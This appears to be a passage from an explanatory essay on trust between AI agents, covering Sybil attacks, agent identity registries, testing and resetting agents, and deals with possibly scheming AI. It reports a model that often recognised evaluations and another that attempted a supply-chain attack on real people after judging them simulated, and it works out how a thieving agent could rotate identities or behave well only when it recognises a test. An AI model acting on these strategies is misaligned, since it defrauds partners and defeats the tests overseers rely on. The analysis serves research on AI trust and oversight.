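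Their experiments give some idea of the size of the problem. With effort hidden and contracts enforced by code, models told to maximise their own payoff in a prisoner's dilemma mostly avoided outright defection, but they scored only 39 out of 100 on a measure of joint welfare. Models told to maximise the group's payoff scored almost 100. Without the hidden effort, the gap shrank from about 60 points to 16. Models given neither instruction scored 87 under the same contracts with hidden effort, so much of the loss came from telling agents to be selfish, which a controller can easily do.

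Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should build agents that care about other parties' welfare. But a single selfish agent can exploit such agents, so agents need a way to verify one another's values. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's code or instructions, which brings back the problem of replaceable parts.

The prospect of future business can encourage effort that a contract can't enforce, if the buyer eventually notices poor cleaning. A seller that takes $80 and skips the work saves $20 once. If the buyer then takes its business elsewhere, the seller loses $20 on each later deal, and careful work pays if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If the buyer keeps buying but pays only $55, the seller loses just $5 on each later deal, and careful work pays only if the discount factor is at least 0.8.

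An enforceable contract can therefore weaken the incentive to do good work. Without one, a prepaid seller that cheats loses the whole relationship, so it does better by being honest if its discount factor is at least 0.75, as before. With the contract, the two sides can fall back on mediocre but genuine readings after a betrayal, so the seller has less to lose. A seller with a discount factor of 0.77 would clean the readings carefully without the contract but carelessly with it, unless its customers were willing to leave.

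## Whether an agent can escape its record through new identities and copies

A customer's threat to leave means little to a seller that can return under a new name. Economists took up this problem when people on early internet forums and auction sites found that they could easily change names. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite a news report about a woman who pretended to have an eating disorder to win sympathy from an online support group. When the group found out, she took new stories to other groups, and at last report she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

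### Why punishing the offender isn't enough

In Friedman and Resnick's model, members of a large population play a prisoner's dilemma each period with randomly chosen partners. Two honest players get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. A defector that meets an honest player gets 2 points, and the honest player loses 1. After each period, a fixed share of the players, α, leaves for reasons outside the game, and newcomers replace them. The chance of staying another period, 1 − α, serves as a discount factor. Anyone can look up what each name has done, but a player can take a new name for free, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a real newcomer.

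If names were permanent, punishing the offender would be enough to deter defection. Players would be honest with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous period. A defector would gain 1 extra point now and lose 2 points next period, so a player with at least an even chance of staying in the game would have no reason to defect. But when new names are free, a player can defect, change its name, meet partners who are honest with newcomers, and defect again.

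Under collective punishment, everyone defects forever once any agent has defected, so a new name offers no protection. In theory this supports full cooperation, but a single mistake or malicious agent ends cooperation for everyone. In a market of 10,000 agents that each make a mistake once in 1,000 periods, about ten mistakes happen every period. A more forgiving version, in which everyone returns to honesty after a few periods, also fails because new mistakes happen before the punishment ends.

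### Newcomers pay dues

The arrangement that still works when agents make mistakes puts newcomers at an initial disadvantage. Veterans with a clean record are honest with each other, and newcomers are honest with each other. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer must be honest, but the veteran may cheat the newcomer in periods chosen by a public random signal.

When α is 0.1, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9, veterans need to collect dues in about 58% of periods. A player that defects and returns under a new name then gains 1 point but loses an average of 1 point in dues, so it has no reason to defect. The average payoff is about 0.95 points per period, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Over a lifetime, each player earns about half a point less than the 10 points it would have earned under full cooperation. The loss is smaller than the dues because the player recovers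 part of them by collecting from later newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement does noticeably better than one in which veterans take dues from newcomers, when mistakes are rare but the population is large enough for some to occur nearly every period. (The proof covers cases where fewer than 30% of players leave each period.) Veterans have to be better off than newcomers by some minimum amount, or players would gain by defecting and starting again as newcomers. Dues are the least wasteful way to create that gap, because veterans gain part of what newcomers lose. The players could waive the dues after any period without a defection, but in a large population there are almost no such periods.

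Staged access, in which newcomers play for low stakes until they have built a reputation, also penalizes taking a new name, but it loses the value of the trade it prevents. Friedman and Resnick therefore rank it below schemes that transfer something from newcomers to veterans. New sellers on eBay, for example, may have to accept lower prices, which benefits their buyers.

### Fifteen periods without access

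In the access example, a user with a discount factor of 0.9 has an honest future worth 1.0x and can steal 0.8x. If it could return under a new name with full access in the next period, it would steal every time, which is worth 8x. Suppose the provider instead gives every new name no access for T periods. A thief that means to behave after its return stays honest now if

0.8x + 0.9^(T + 1) × 1.0x ≤ 1.0x

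The second term has to fall to 0.2x, which takes a wait of at least 15 periods. A thief that steals again after every wait gets 0.98x in total, which is also less than it would earn by being honest.

Honest newcomers also have to wait, so their future access is worth only 0.9^15, or about 21%, of what immediate access would be worth. If the discount factor reflects the chance that a relationship ends for unrelated reasons, about four in five of their relationships end before they get any access.

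An entry fee can also deter theft. A thief would have to pay the fee again in the period after its theft, so the fee must be at least 0.78x. This leaves an honest newcomer with 22% of the value of free access, only slightly more than the wait does. But the provider receives the fee and could return it to users through lower prices, whereas nobody receives the value lost during the 15 periods of waiting.

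Friedman and Resnick see two problems with fees. If the organiser shares the money among current players, some will stay only to collect it. If it doesn't, the fee drives some players away. In their example, some players care 100 times less about money than others, so a fee that costs a rich player 1 point costs a poor one 100, while a lifetime of cooperation is worth only 10. Trade between agents is mostly about money, so wealth matters less there, but honest users still differ in what they earn. A user that makes only 0.05x per period has a future worth 0.5x, so it won't pay 0.78x to enter.

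A bond is better for honest users than a fee because they get the bond back when they leave. But a fee doesn't require an authority to decide who forfeits it, while a bond does, as Friedman and Resnick point out.

### Ageing sixteen identities at once

The analysis so far assumes that the controller has only one identity at a time, but it can register 16 agents at once and leave them idle until they all gain access after 15 periods. It then steals with one of them each period and immediately registers a replacement. By the time it has used the sixteenth, the first replacement has finished its wait. The controller earns 0.8x every period instead of 0.1x, and it can trade honestly under an older name during the initial delay.

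Two identities are enough to defeat the rule. A controller that alternates between them can steal every eight periods, which is worth 1.4x, compared with 1.0x for staying honest. Lengthening the wait makes the problem worse. If the provider doubles the cycle to 32 periods, the controller needs 32 idle identities, while an honest newcomer gets about 4% of the value of immediate access.

The comparison assumes that the controller's honest business doesn't grow with the number of names it uses. If each name could earn 0.1x honestly, 16 of them would bring in 1.6x per period, and stealing with one name at a time would no longer be attractive. Some controllers may be in that position, but a start-up with one product will make roughly the same sales under 16 names as under one.

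Small starting stakes have the same weakness as waiting, because sixteen copies can move up a provider's access schedule at the same time while earning income from honest work.

The dues therefore have to cost something for each identity. A bond of 0.7x, the earlier threshold for a complete stranger, does this. The rotating thief takes 0.8x and forfeits 0.7x each period, which leaves it with the 0.1x it could have earned honestly. However, the controller could steal with all 16 identities in the same period and net 0.1x on each, for a total of 1.6x. The provider can prevent this by raising the bond to 0.8x, or by capping the controller's total access at x, however many copies it runs. The cap is cheaper for honest users, but the provider needs to know which identities have the same controller.

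### Why strangers can't prove that they are distinct

In a Sybil attack, one controller runs many identities that appear to be separate parties. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that a network of strangers can't rule this out without a central authority to vouch for them, except under conditions that no large network is likely to meet.

He argues that the only direct evidence that two identities belong to different parties is that they can do something one party couldn't do alone, such as solve two hard computing puzzles within a minute. But participants differ in computing power, so a controller with 1,000 times the power of the weakest honest participant can pass the test as 1,000 participants. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise a single machine can solve one puzzle after another and collect unlimited identities.

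Storage tests work a little better. A checker can send each identity a large file of random data and keep asking for pieces of it, so the identity has to keep storing it, but this takes up most of the space on honest participants' disks. A waiting period is about the weakest test of this kind, because one idle machine can maintain any number of identities while they all wait at once.

Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. Once a controller has enough fake identities to meet the required number of vouchers, they can vouch for as many more as it likes. Some fakes can get in simply because honest participants coordinate poorly. Suppose 100 honest participants test newcomers at different times, and admission takes five vouchers. One ordinary machine can pass the tests of a different group of five under each new name, and so gain 20 identities.

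A market could instead accept that some identities are fake and look for a formula that gives their ratings no influence. Symmetric formulas, such as PageRank, the method behind Google's original search ranking, calculate scores only from the pattern of who rated whom. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman showed in 2005 that no symmetric formula can guarantee that fake identities won't improve their controller's rank. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, notes that this is true even if the controller can add only one fake identity.

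A controller that can add many identities could build a replica of the entire market, in which fake traders rate each other exactly as the real ones do. The formula uses only the pattern of ratings, so it must give the replica of the best trader the same score as the original.

The solution is to break the symmetry by starting from somebody the buyer already trusts. Suppose the Nairobi start-up trusts a farmers' cooperative up to $50, and the cooperative trusts the soil agent up to $20. A method called max-flow measures how much trust can pass along such chains. Under this method, the soil agent can't score more than $20, no matter how many fake traders praise it.

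But each fake trader behind the soil agent can also score up to $20. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) counts this as a successful attack, because the fake identities' combined score can grow without limit while their controller does no further honest work. A thousand fake sellers with modest scores could do more damage than a single seller with an excellent score.

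*AgentValve* (2026) applies the idea to payments by limiting what a buyer can risk to the trust that honest agents extend to a whole region of the network. Adding identities inside the region doesn't raise that limit. If purchases from all the names behind the soil agent draw on the same $20, its controller gains nothing from the extra names. The limit would apply to the controller even if nobody knows who the controller is. But a newcomer whom nobody trusts yet can't sell anything.

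### What the agent registries show

The identity and rating registries of ERC-8004 let anyone register any number of agents, so they are a natural place to look for Sybil attacks. Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's account got its first money and flagged reviewers whose trails led back to the same account. They then worked out what would be left without the flagged ratings:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
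|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as linked | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, most rated agents would have no record without the suspicious ratings. A shared source of money doesn't prove a shared controller, since customers of the same exchange or platform may also get their first funds from one account. But the largest groups also behaved alike, working through long lists of agents and repeating the same scores and labels. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times, and only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses.

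Among agents with both flagged and other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so they don't all look like flattery. Sabotage might explain some of this, but Xiong and colleagues think the pattern looks more like software posting ratings in bulk.

Similar caution applies to the registrations. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created 48% of all identities, and 1% of the accounts own 58.5% of all identities. Some large holders are platforms that register agents for other people. An account linked to one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

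Little money has been at stake so far. The typical agent on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received 70 cents, and they did not establish whether anyone lost money because of a false rating. That is still 259 times what it costs to push a typical agent's score over a threshold of 90. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each controller rather than each address, either by grouping reviewers with a common source of funds or by checking their identities. Grouping would catch careless controllers, but one that knew about the filter could fund each account from a different source.

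### Many copies under one name

Copying can also work against a controller. Suppose 100 copies of an agent share one name, each with x of access, and the provider shuts them all out after a single theft. With a discount factor of 0.9, a copy that steals gains 0.8x but ends future access worth 100x, so the controller has a strong reason to watch its copies closely.

The shared name doesn't deter a controller that plans to use all the copies at once. At a discount factor of 0.85, the 100 copies can steal 80x together, while staying honest is worth 67x. A single agent faces the same tradeoff, because the number of copies multiplies both the theft and the value of staying honest.

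False accusations also become more harmful. If the provider wrongly accuses each copy once in 1,000 periods, the group has a 9.5% chance per period of losing everything. This cuts the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81 and the value of an honest future to 0.54x per copy, so a controller that used to be honest would now gain more by stealing with every copy. A provider that deals with large groups of copies should probably punish an isolated offence less severely than a coordinated one.

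Lighter penalties create a different problem when the copies belong to different people. Many businesses might run the same vendor's agent under the vendor's name. If a theft by one of 100 such businesses reduces everyone's future trade by 1%, the thief gains 0.8x and loses about 0.01x, while the other 99 bear the rest of the loss. The economist Jean Tirole analysed such collective reputations in 1996. Outsiders judge members partly by the group's past because they can't observe each individual's record well. New members may therefore inherit distrust their predecessors earned, which gives them less reason to behave well.

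Copies that share a name can each sign their work with their own cryptographic key, so that the vendor can find the thief and expel it. Few human groups have this remedy, and not every software system uses it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a Chinese identity scheme in which agents that a parent agent creates on the same server inherit both the parent's key and its link to the owner. A shared key suits a single owner who answers for all the agents, but it wouldn't help a group of businesses tell its members apart.

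### When the owner or the model changes

An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer along with its record, so a controller can skip the waiting period by buying an established identity. An honest newcomer facing 15 periods without access would pay up to 0.79x for one, and a thief planning to use it once would pay up to 0.8x, so the price does almost nothing to keep thieves out.

The chance to sell an agent's name gives a controller that is about to retire the agent a reason to keep its record clean. Friedman and Resnick credit this point to the economist Steven Tadelis, who also found that trade in names makes a good name less informative but not worthless. A market could warn buyers whenever a token changes hands, but a controller can avoid triggering the warning by handing over the private key without transferring the token.

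The same owner can also replace the model behind a name, which *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists among the main threats to agent identity. Suppose the owner secretly switches to a cheaper model, raising income from 0.1x to 0.15x per period until customers notice and leave for good. At a discount factor of 0.9, the swap is profitable only if customers take at least 11 periods to notice. Customers who regularly test a seller's work can therefore deter a swap without inspecting the model. For work whose faults take months to appear, they would need some proof of which model did it.

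### Tying agents to a person or company

Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary issue each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for a given market, which the holder can't replace. People can still use ordinary names, but others treat them badly if they do, so anyone who intends to be honest takes the permanent identifier. Newcomers then don't need to go through a waiting period or pay a fee. In the access example, theft would again mean permanent exclusion, so a user with a discount factor of 0.9 would do better by being honest.

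The intermediary doesn't have to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography by analogy with an envelope. The applicant writes the new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope too, and the carbon copies its signature onto the sheet. The intermediary then knows that the applicant has a permanent name, but not what the name is. The applicant should wait before using the name, because the timing could otherwise reveal whose it is.

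Current proposals for AI agents mostly aim to provide both a lasting identity, which reputation requires, and a way to tell whose identity it is, which a court needs. People in finance call this "know your agent", after the checks banks make on their customers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes it as establishing which agent is acting, for whom, and with what authority. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that tying agents to an accountable person or organisation is the only workable approach today, because an AI system has no legal status.

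The schemes differ mainly in who can find out the controller's name:

| Scheme | What stands behind the agent | Who can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifiers (Friedman and Resnick) | One person, with one name per market | Nobody, if the applicant is careful |
| China's identity layer (*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*) | A person whose identity the state has verified | Two state bodies that combine their records |
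| Independent registry (*Law at the Speed of AI*) | A registered legal person | The registrar, which owes duties to a court or regulator |
| Algorithmic corporations (Arbel and colleagues) | A company that humans own and AI systems run | Anyone who traces its ownership through the registry |

In the Chinese scheme, the Ministry of Public Security knows which person a reference number belongs to, and the State Information Center knows which agents are linked to that number. Linking an agent is voluntary. Owners verify their identity only once, so adding another agent takes one more step. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, a bank could check an agent's signature against the registry within milliseconds.

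None of these schemes is designed to count the agents themselves. Tests of personhood rely on people's bodies or social ties, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that agents have neither and cost almost nothing to duplicate. It suggests fingerprinting models, having operators vouch for their agents, or requiring deposits, but finds no current standard that can guarantee two agents are separate parties.

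Counting controllers is enough for most purposes if partners can see when two agents share a controller. If a credential shows only that a verified person is behind an agent, that person can still use one agent to endorse another. Reid and colleagues therefore want other agents to be able to recognise a common controller, so that a reputation system can disregard a hundred endorsements that all come from one person.

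A controller can also create many legal persons. If forming a company costs $200, 16 identities cost $3,200. When access is worth $100 and a thief takes $80, this is enough to deter theft even if no victim goes to court, because registration works like an entry fee that is larger than the theft. When access is worth $10,000, the fee is too small, and the registry has to trace each company to its owners, who may be stand-ins. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend out their true identities, but that seems less certain if somebody pays them.

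Once a registrar can name the controller, a victim may be able to sue, so agreements no longer have to be entirely self-enforcing. Even weak enforcement helps, because the user with a discount factor of 0.85 gains 0.13x more from stealing than from staying honest, and a one-in-six chance of having to repay the 0.8x would deter it. Permanent exclusion works even in disputes too small for a court.

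These systems are at an early stage. The technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but *Law at the Speed of AI* finds no widely trusted body that issues them to agents. Software companies increasingly issue their own agent identities in different formats, so a theft recorded in one company's system may not appear on the controller's record in another. A single identity for every market would fix that, but it would also let anyone who deals with a controller in one market see what it does in all the others. Friedman and Resnick expected people to want narrower identities in sensitive fields, and a business may likewise not want its competitors to see everything its agents buy.

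## What changes when one party can copy, test or reset the other

So far, copying has mostly helped controllers whose agents have something to hide. But a partner or developer with a copy of an agent can run the copy first to see whether it steals, which no buyer can do with a human supplier. The partner or developer can also wipe the agent's memory and make the same offer again.

### Testing a copy before granting access

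Suppose the provider and the user in the access example deal only once. With no later periods to lose, the user does better to take 0.8x than to earn 0.1x. Now let the provider hold a copy of the user's agent and, with probability p, run it in a simulated version of the deal first. If the copy steals, the provider cancels the deal. An honest agent earns 0.1x either way, while a thief gets its 0.8x only if there was no test. Honesty pays when

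0.1x ≥ (1 − p) × 0.8x

which means that p must be at least 7/8. This is the same 0.875 that separated honest users from thieves in the repeated deal, because the chance of a test now does the work that the chance of future business did there. The result holds only if the copy does exactly what the agent would do and the agent can't tell the test from the real deal.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, asked how often a party would pay for such a test. In their example, Alice has $100,000 that an AI assistant from a company called Bobble could manage. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in isolation and find out whether it will cooperate.

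Testing every time would not be stable. Bobble would always cooperate, so Alice could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly, which would tempt Bobble to defect. In one stable outcome, Alice tests five times out of six and trusts blindly otherwise, and Bobble cooperates 93% of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000, whereas without tests Alice would walk away and both would get nothing. In another stable outcome, Bobble defects most of the time and Alice leaves without testing.

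Bobble defects at a rate equal to the cost of the test divided by $100,000, so a cheaper test makes it defect less often. Alice still tests five times out of six, because at that rate Bobble gains nothing by changing its behaviour. If the test cost $20,000, Bobble would defect a fifth of the time and Alice would gain nothing.

The same method gives a limit on the cost of a test in the access example, where $100 of access earns the provider $10, or loses it $80 if the user steals. With a $2 test, users steal 2.5% of the time and the provider gains $7.75 on average. Testing stops being worthwhile when a test costs about $8.90. For 5 cents of access, the limit is less than half a cent, which may not cover the cost of running the agent through the whole job.

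### When a test does harm

Kovařík and colleagues prove that a test that takes few enough resources can make both sides better off when lack of trust in the tested party is the only obstacle to a deal. In other situations, it can hurt both. In one of their examples, two people could start a successful business, and the second would protect the profits with a four-letter password. The first wouldn't risk jail by guessing it. But if the first could simulate the second, they would learn the password, so the second would refuse to join.

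A price limit is the same kind of secret. A buyer with a copy of the soil agent could try one price after another until it found that the agent would accept anything above its cost of $60. The seller would then get almost none of the $40 joint gain. A careful controller might therefore share a copy of the software that prepares the readings but not the software that negotiates.

The ability to test an agent can also hurt the tester, even if the test is free. A controller could build a selling agent that refuses any price below $95. A buyer that can't test the agent has reason to doubt that it will refuse lower offers, and so to hold out for less, but a buyer that has seen it refuse $94 can only pay at least $95 or leave.

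The controller could also supply an honest copy and then run a different agent in the real deal, unless it agreed to the configuration binding that Hu and colleagues propose.

### When the agent's choice is partly random

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an agent might be honest in a test and steal in the deal that follows. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines tests that reveal only an agent's odds of cooperating. In one example, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000, and she and Bob share a $40,000 profit if it cooperates. Testing the robot costs $2,000.

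Suppose Bob builds a robot that cooperates 83.5% of the time. Alice pays $2,000 to test it, learns the odds and finds that lending still brings a tiny expected profit. She can't recover the $2,000, so she lends. But that profit is less than the test cost, and since Bob can foresee all this, Alice has no reason to pay for a test. Without one, she walks away rather than lend blindly.

The option of a smaller stake can save the deal. Kovařík and colleagues let Alice trust the robot partially, which halves the profit but cuts her possible loss to $25,000. They assume that the robot can't tell which option she has chosen. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice prefers partial trust, which earns Bob less. Bob therefore usually keeps the rate at that level, and both sides profit if the test is cheap enough. Staged access gives a provider this kind of intermediate option.

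### Suspecting a test and recognising one

Suppose an agent can recognise a share s of the tests, and real deals never look like tests to it. It can behave well whenever it recognises a test and steal the rest of the time. The provider catches it only in a test that it fails to recognise, so the condition for honesty becomes

p × (1 − s) ≥ 7/8

Even if the provider tests before every deal, theft pays once the agent recognises more than one test in eight.

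An agent that suspects a test equally often in tests and in real deals can't use its suspicion to behave well only when tested. If it thinks any deal might be a test, it has a reason to behave well in real deals too. The risk to the provider therefore depends on how much more often the agent suspects a test during tests than during real deals.

A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI discusses its testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The 96% is higher than 7/8, but the two numbers measure different things. The 96% counts the runs in which the model considered the possibility, not how likely the model thought it was. It also doesn't measure how often the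 model considers this in real work.

Some evidence suggests that tests remain useful even when models suspect they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that reason a lot about being tested. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, whereas a model that behaved well only when it thought it was being tested would do the opposite. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use. But OpenAI expects newer models to get better at spotting signs of a test, such as synthetic data or inconsistent responses from simulated tools.

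An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its conduct worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, attempted a software supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In the access example, suspicion deters theft because an agent that fails a test loses the deal. But suspicion removes a reason for restraint if it leads the agent to believe that nothing real is at stake.

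Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or test awareness was the cause. The published figures don't settle this. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to affect a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this improved or worsened the model's conduct.

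A provider could avoid part of the problem by testing the agent with a decoy in a real deal. It could give the user's agent access to a genuine account and place a plausible but worthless customer list within reach. The agent would see no simulated tools and would have to judge whether the list was real. Decoys don't require a copy of the agent, but they stop working once thieves learn to recognize them.

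### Wiping an agent's memory

A threat to stop dealing with a cheat works only if the victim remembers the cheating. In the data swap, a soil agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can earn $80 by cheating once or expect $100 from staying honest. If the photo agent might lose its memory of the theft before the next week and continue the swap as before, cheating is worth $80 plus $90 times the probability of that loss. Cheating is therefore worth more than honesty if the probability is above 22%.

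The photo agent's controller can prevent this by keeping a log outside the agent. An agent can't protect itself this way if its developer or host controls both its memory and its log.

Resets also let a partner retry a negotiation. This often requires no special access. Many agents start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so a buyer can retry by opening a new conversation. If the soil agent accepts a bad offer 1% of the time, a buyer that makes the offer 230 times has a 90% chance of getting it accepted at least once.

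The more attempts a buyer gets, the smaller the share of low offers the agent can safely accept. Suppose a buyer gains $20 at the usual price of $80 and would gain $35 at $65. The soil agent wants to accept some $65 offers, since it still makes $5 and some buyers can't pay more. If a refusal ends the negotiation, it can accept up to 57% of these offers before buyers who could pay $80 start offering $65. If each buyer can try ten times, it can accept only about 8% on each attempt, and if they can try 100 times, less than 1%. An agent that doesn't know how many attempts a buyer has made is safe only if it refuses every low offer.

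### Not knowing how often one has been asked

Game theorists call this condition imperfect recall. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein illustrated it in 1997 with an absent-minded driver who has to take the second motorway exit to get home. The first exit leads somewhere dangerous, and missing both means a night in a motel. The exits look alike, and the driver can't remember whether one has already gone by.

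An agent that faces one test and then one real deal, with a memory reset in between, is in the same position. It gets nothing if it steals in the test, 0.8x if it is honest in the test and steals in the deal, and 0.1x if it is honest both times.

The agent has to choose one rule to follow in both the test and the real deal, and if the rule can't involve chance, the best one is to be honest. The agent might instead reason that there is a 50% chance that it is in the real deal, so stealing is worth 0.4x and honesty only 0.1x. But the same reasoning would lead it to steal in the test, and it would never reach the deal.

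An agent that can act at random does better. If it is honest with probability h each time, it earns an average of

0.8xh(1 − h) + 0.1xh²

This payoff is highest when h is 4/7 (about 57%). It is then 0.23x, more than twice the payoff from honesty. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry showed, also in 1997, that a driver who follows the best rule has no reason to abandon it on reaching an exit, if the driver correctly works out the probability of being at each exit.

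More tests solve the provider's problem. Suppose the agent must pass n tests, with a memory reset after each, before it gets access. Its average earnings are hⁿ(0.8 − 0.7h)x, and from seven tests onwards it does best by always being honest. With seven tests, 7/8 of the occasions are tests, which is the same threshold as before. The provider earns $10 on $100 of access, so each of the seven tests has to cost less than $1.43. The provider must also always cancel the deal after a single failure, even when giving the agent access still looks worth the risk.

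### Deals between developers and misaligned AI systems

The developer of an AI system can copy, test, reset and retrain it, which gives the developer more power over the system than any trading partner has. Some researchers still think developers should offer deals to AI systems that may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris imagine a laboratory in March 2028 that has automated software engineering but whose safety team doesn't know whether its AI is scheming, meaning secretly working against it. They suggest paying such systems to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. In his summary, *Linkpost* (2025), Shlegeris concedes that an AI powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't accept, but argues that a weaker one might have no better option.

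Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of succeeding if it keeps scheming, and the developer offers it a fifth of what success would bring. The AI does better to accept if it thinks the developer is more than 25% likely to keep the promise. If its chance of succeeding were 50%, it would refuse even a promise it fully believed.

Alexa Pan of Redwood Research argues in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that for deals with AIs to work, the AIs only need to act as if they can make them, whether or not they have feelings.

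Even 25% may be more trust than the AI has reason to give. The developer controls almost everything the AI sees, so the offer could be a test. The AI also has to move first. Once it has revealed its misalignment, it has nothing left to withhold if the developer doesn't pay. This is the last-step problem from the soil sale. A commenter on Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* points out that people can wipe the AI's memory and repeat the offer until they get everything it is willing to tell them. If it would confess in only 1% of runs, 1,000 runs would almost certainly produce a confession, and the developer could then decline to pay.

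Long delays add to the doubt. Another commenter on Finnveden's notes warns that no company can guarantee how people will treat its models in the distant future, because by then it may not have the power to keep its promises. Making such promises might damage the credibility of human promises in general.

A developer that expects to make more deals risks its reputation by breaking its word, because later models may learn from their training data how it treated earlier ones. But the developer also chooses that data, so reputation works best as a deterrent if people outside the company keep the record.

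Lukas Finnveden has proposed that companies promise never to lie to a model in messages that contain a particular phrase, and teach their models about the promise. A company could then keep using deceptive tests without making every offer look like a test. A single lie in a message with the phrase could destroy models' trust in the phrase, and the company would have to keep outsiders from using it.

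*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests avoiding long-term promises where possible and prioritizing deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon. Splitting the exchange would also help. If the AI's knowledge comes in separate pieces and the AI can use the payment straight away, a developer could pay for one piece before asking for the next. This wouldn't work for a plain admission of misalignment, which the AI has to give all at once.

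Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the law instead, by giving AIs some of the rights companies have, including the rights to make contracts and hold property. They argue that people and advanced AIs are now in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, although the conflict would be costly for both. If AIs had these rights, both sides could earn more from continued trade than from attacking first.

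A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that people cannot credibly promise to honour an AI's right to good treatment, especially as AI becomes more capable. Contract rights are more credible because people who break them lose the gains from future trade. That incentive weakens if the developer can replace the AI with a cheaper model that does the same work.

A right to sue is also worth little to an AI that doesn't remember the contract, and a developer could erase that memory by resetting the AI to its state before the agreement. Someone outside the company would therefore have to hold the contract and have the power to enforce it. Under present law, a developer could approximate this by contracting with a person or foundation that agreed to act for the AI, but the AI would then have to trust that party too.

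## Whether compute, data and model weights can be released in stages

Controllers can copy their agents and much of what the agents trade. The access example assumed that a provider could shut a thief out for good. A cloud company can cut off computing time by refusing to run the customer's next job, but it can't cut off access to a dataset or model that the customer has already downloaded.

| | Are parts useful on their own? | Can the provider withdraw it? | Can the receiver copy it? |
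|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing time** | Yes | Yes, from the next hour on | No |
| **Data** | Usually | No | Yes |
| **Model weights** | Hardly ever | No | Yes |

Computing time is the easiest to stage. If a buyer pays by the hour, neither side risks much more than an hour of payment or computing. Long jobs are riskier for the buyer, because a training run that needs 1,000 hours may be worth little after 990, and the provider could demand more money for the last ten. The buyer can protect itself by regularly saving the state of the run somewhere else, so another provider could finish it.

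Data is easy to release in batches, as with the soil readings, but a buyer that breaks a promise not to resell it keeps every batch it has already received. The seller can only withhold later batches. This is a strong deterrent if the data goes stale quickly, as weather readings do, but it does not deter a buyer that wanted only one batch.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with the whole file and suitable chips can run the model, but releasing part of the file doesn't give people a partly working model. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the final piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users couldn't use the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Shevlane concludes that no amount of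 partial disclosure can limit people to good uses of a technology.

Once a provider can't withdraw access, it loses its main deterrent. Suppose the user in the access example earns its 0.1x per period by running a model. If the user has the weights, it keeps earning 0.1x after the provider shuts it out. Stealing then brings in 0.8x without losing the user any future income, so even a very patient user has no reason to be honest.

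The provider can still withhold updates. At a discount factor of 0.9, this deters theft only if a copy without updates loses at least 78% of its earning power from the next period on. Small updates probably aren't worth that much. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for running models on users' own devices, puts minor updates such as safety patches at 2–5% of a model's weights. Sending only the changed weights makes these updates easy to deliver, but to deter theft, a provider would probably have to threaten to withhold a whole new model.

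### A good that is worthless until its last piece arrives

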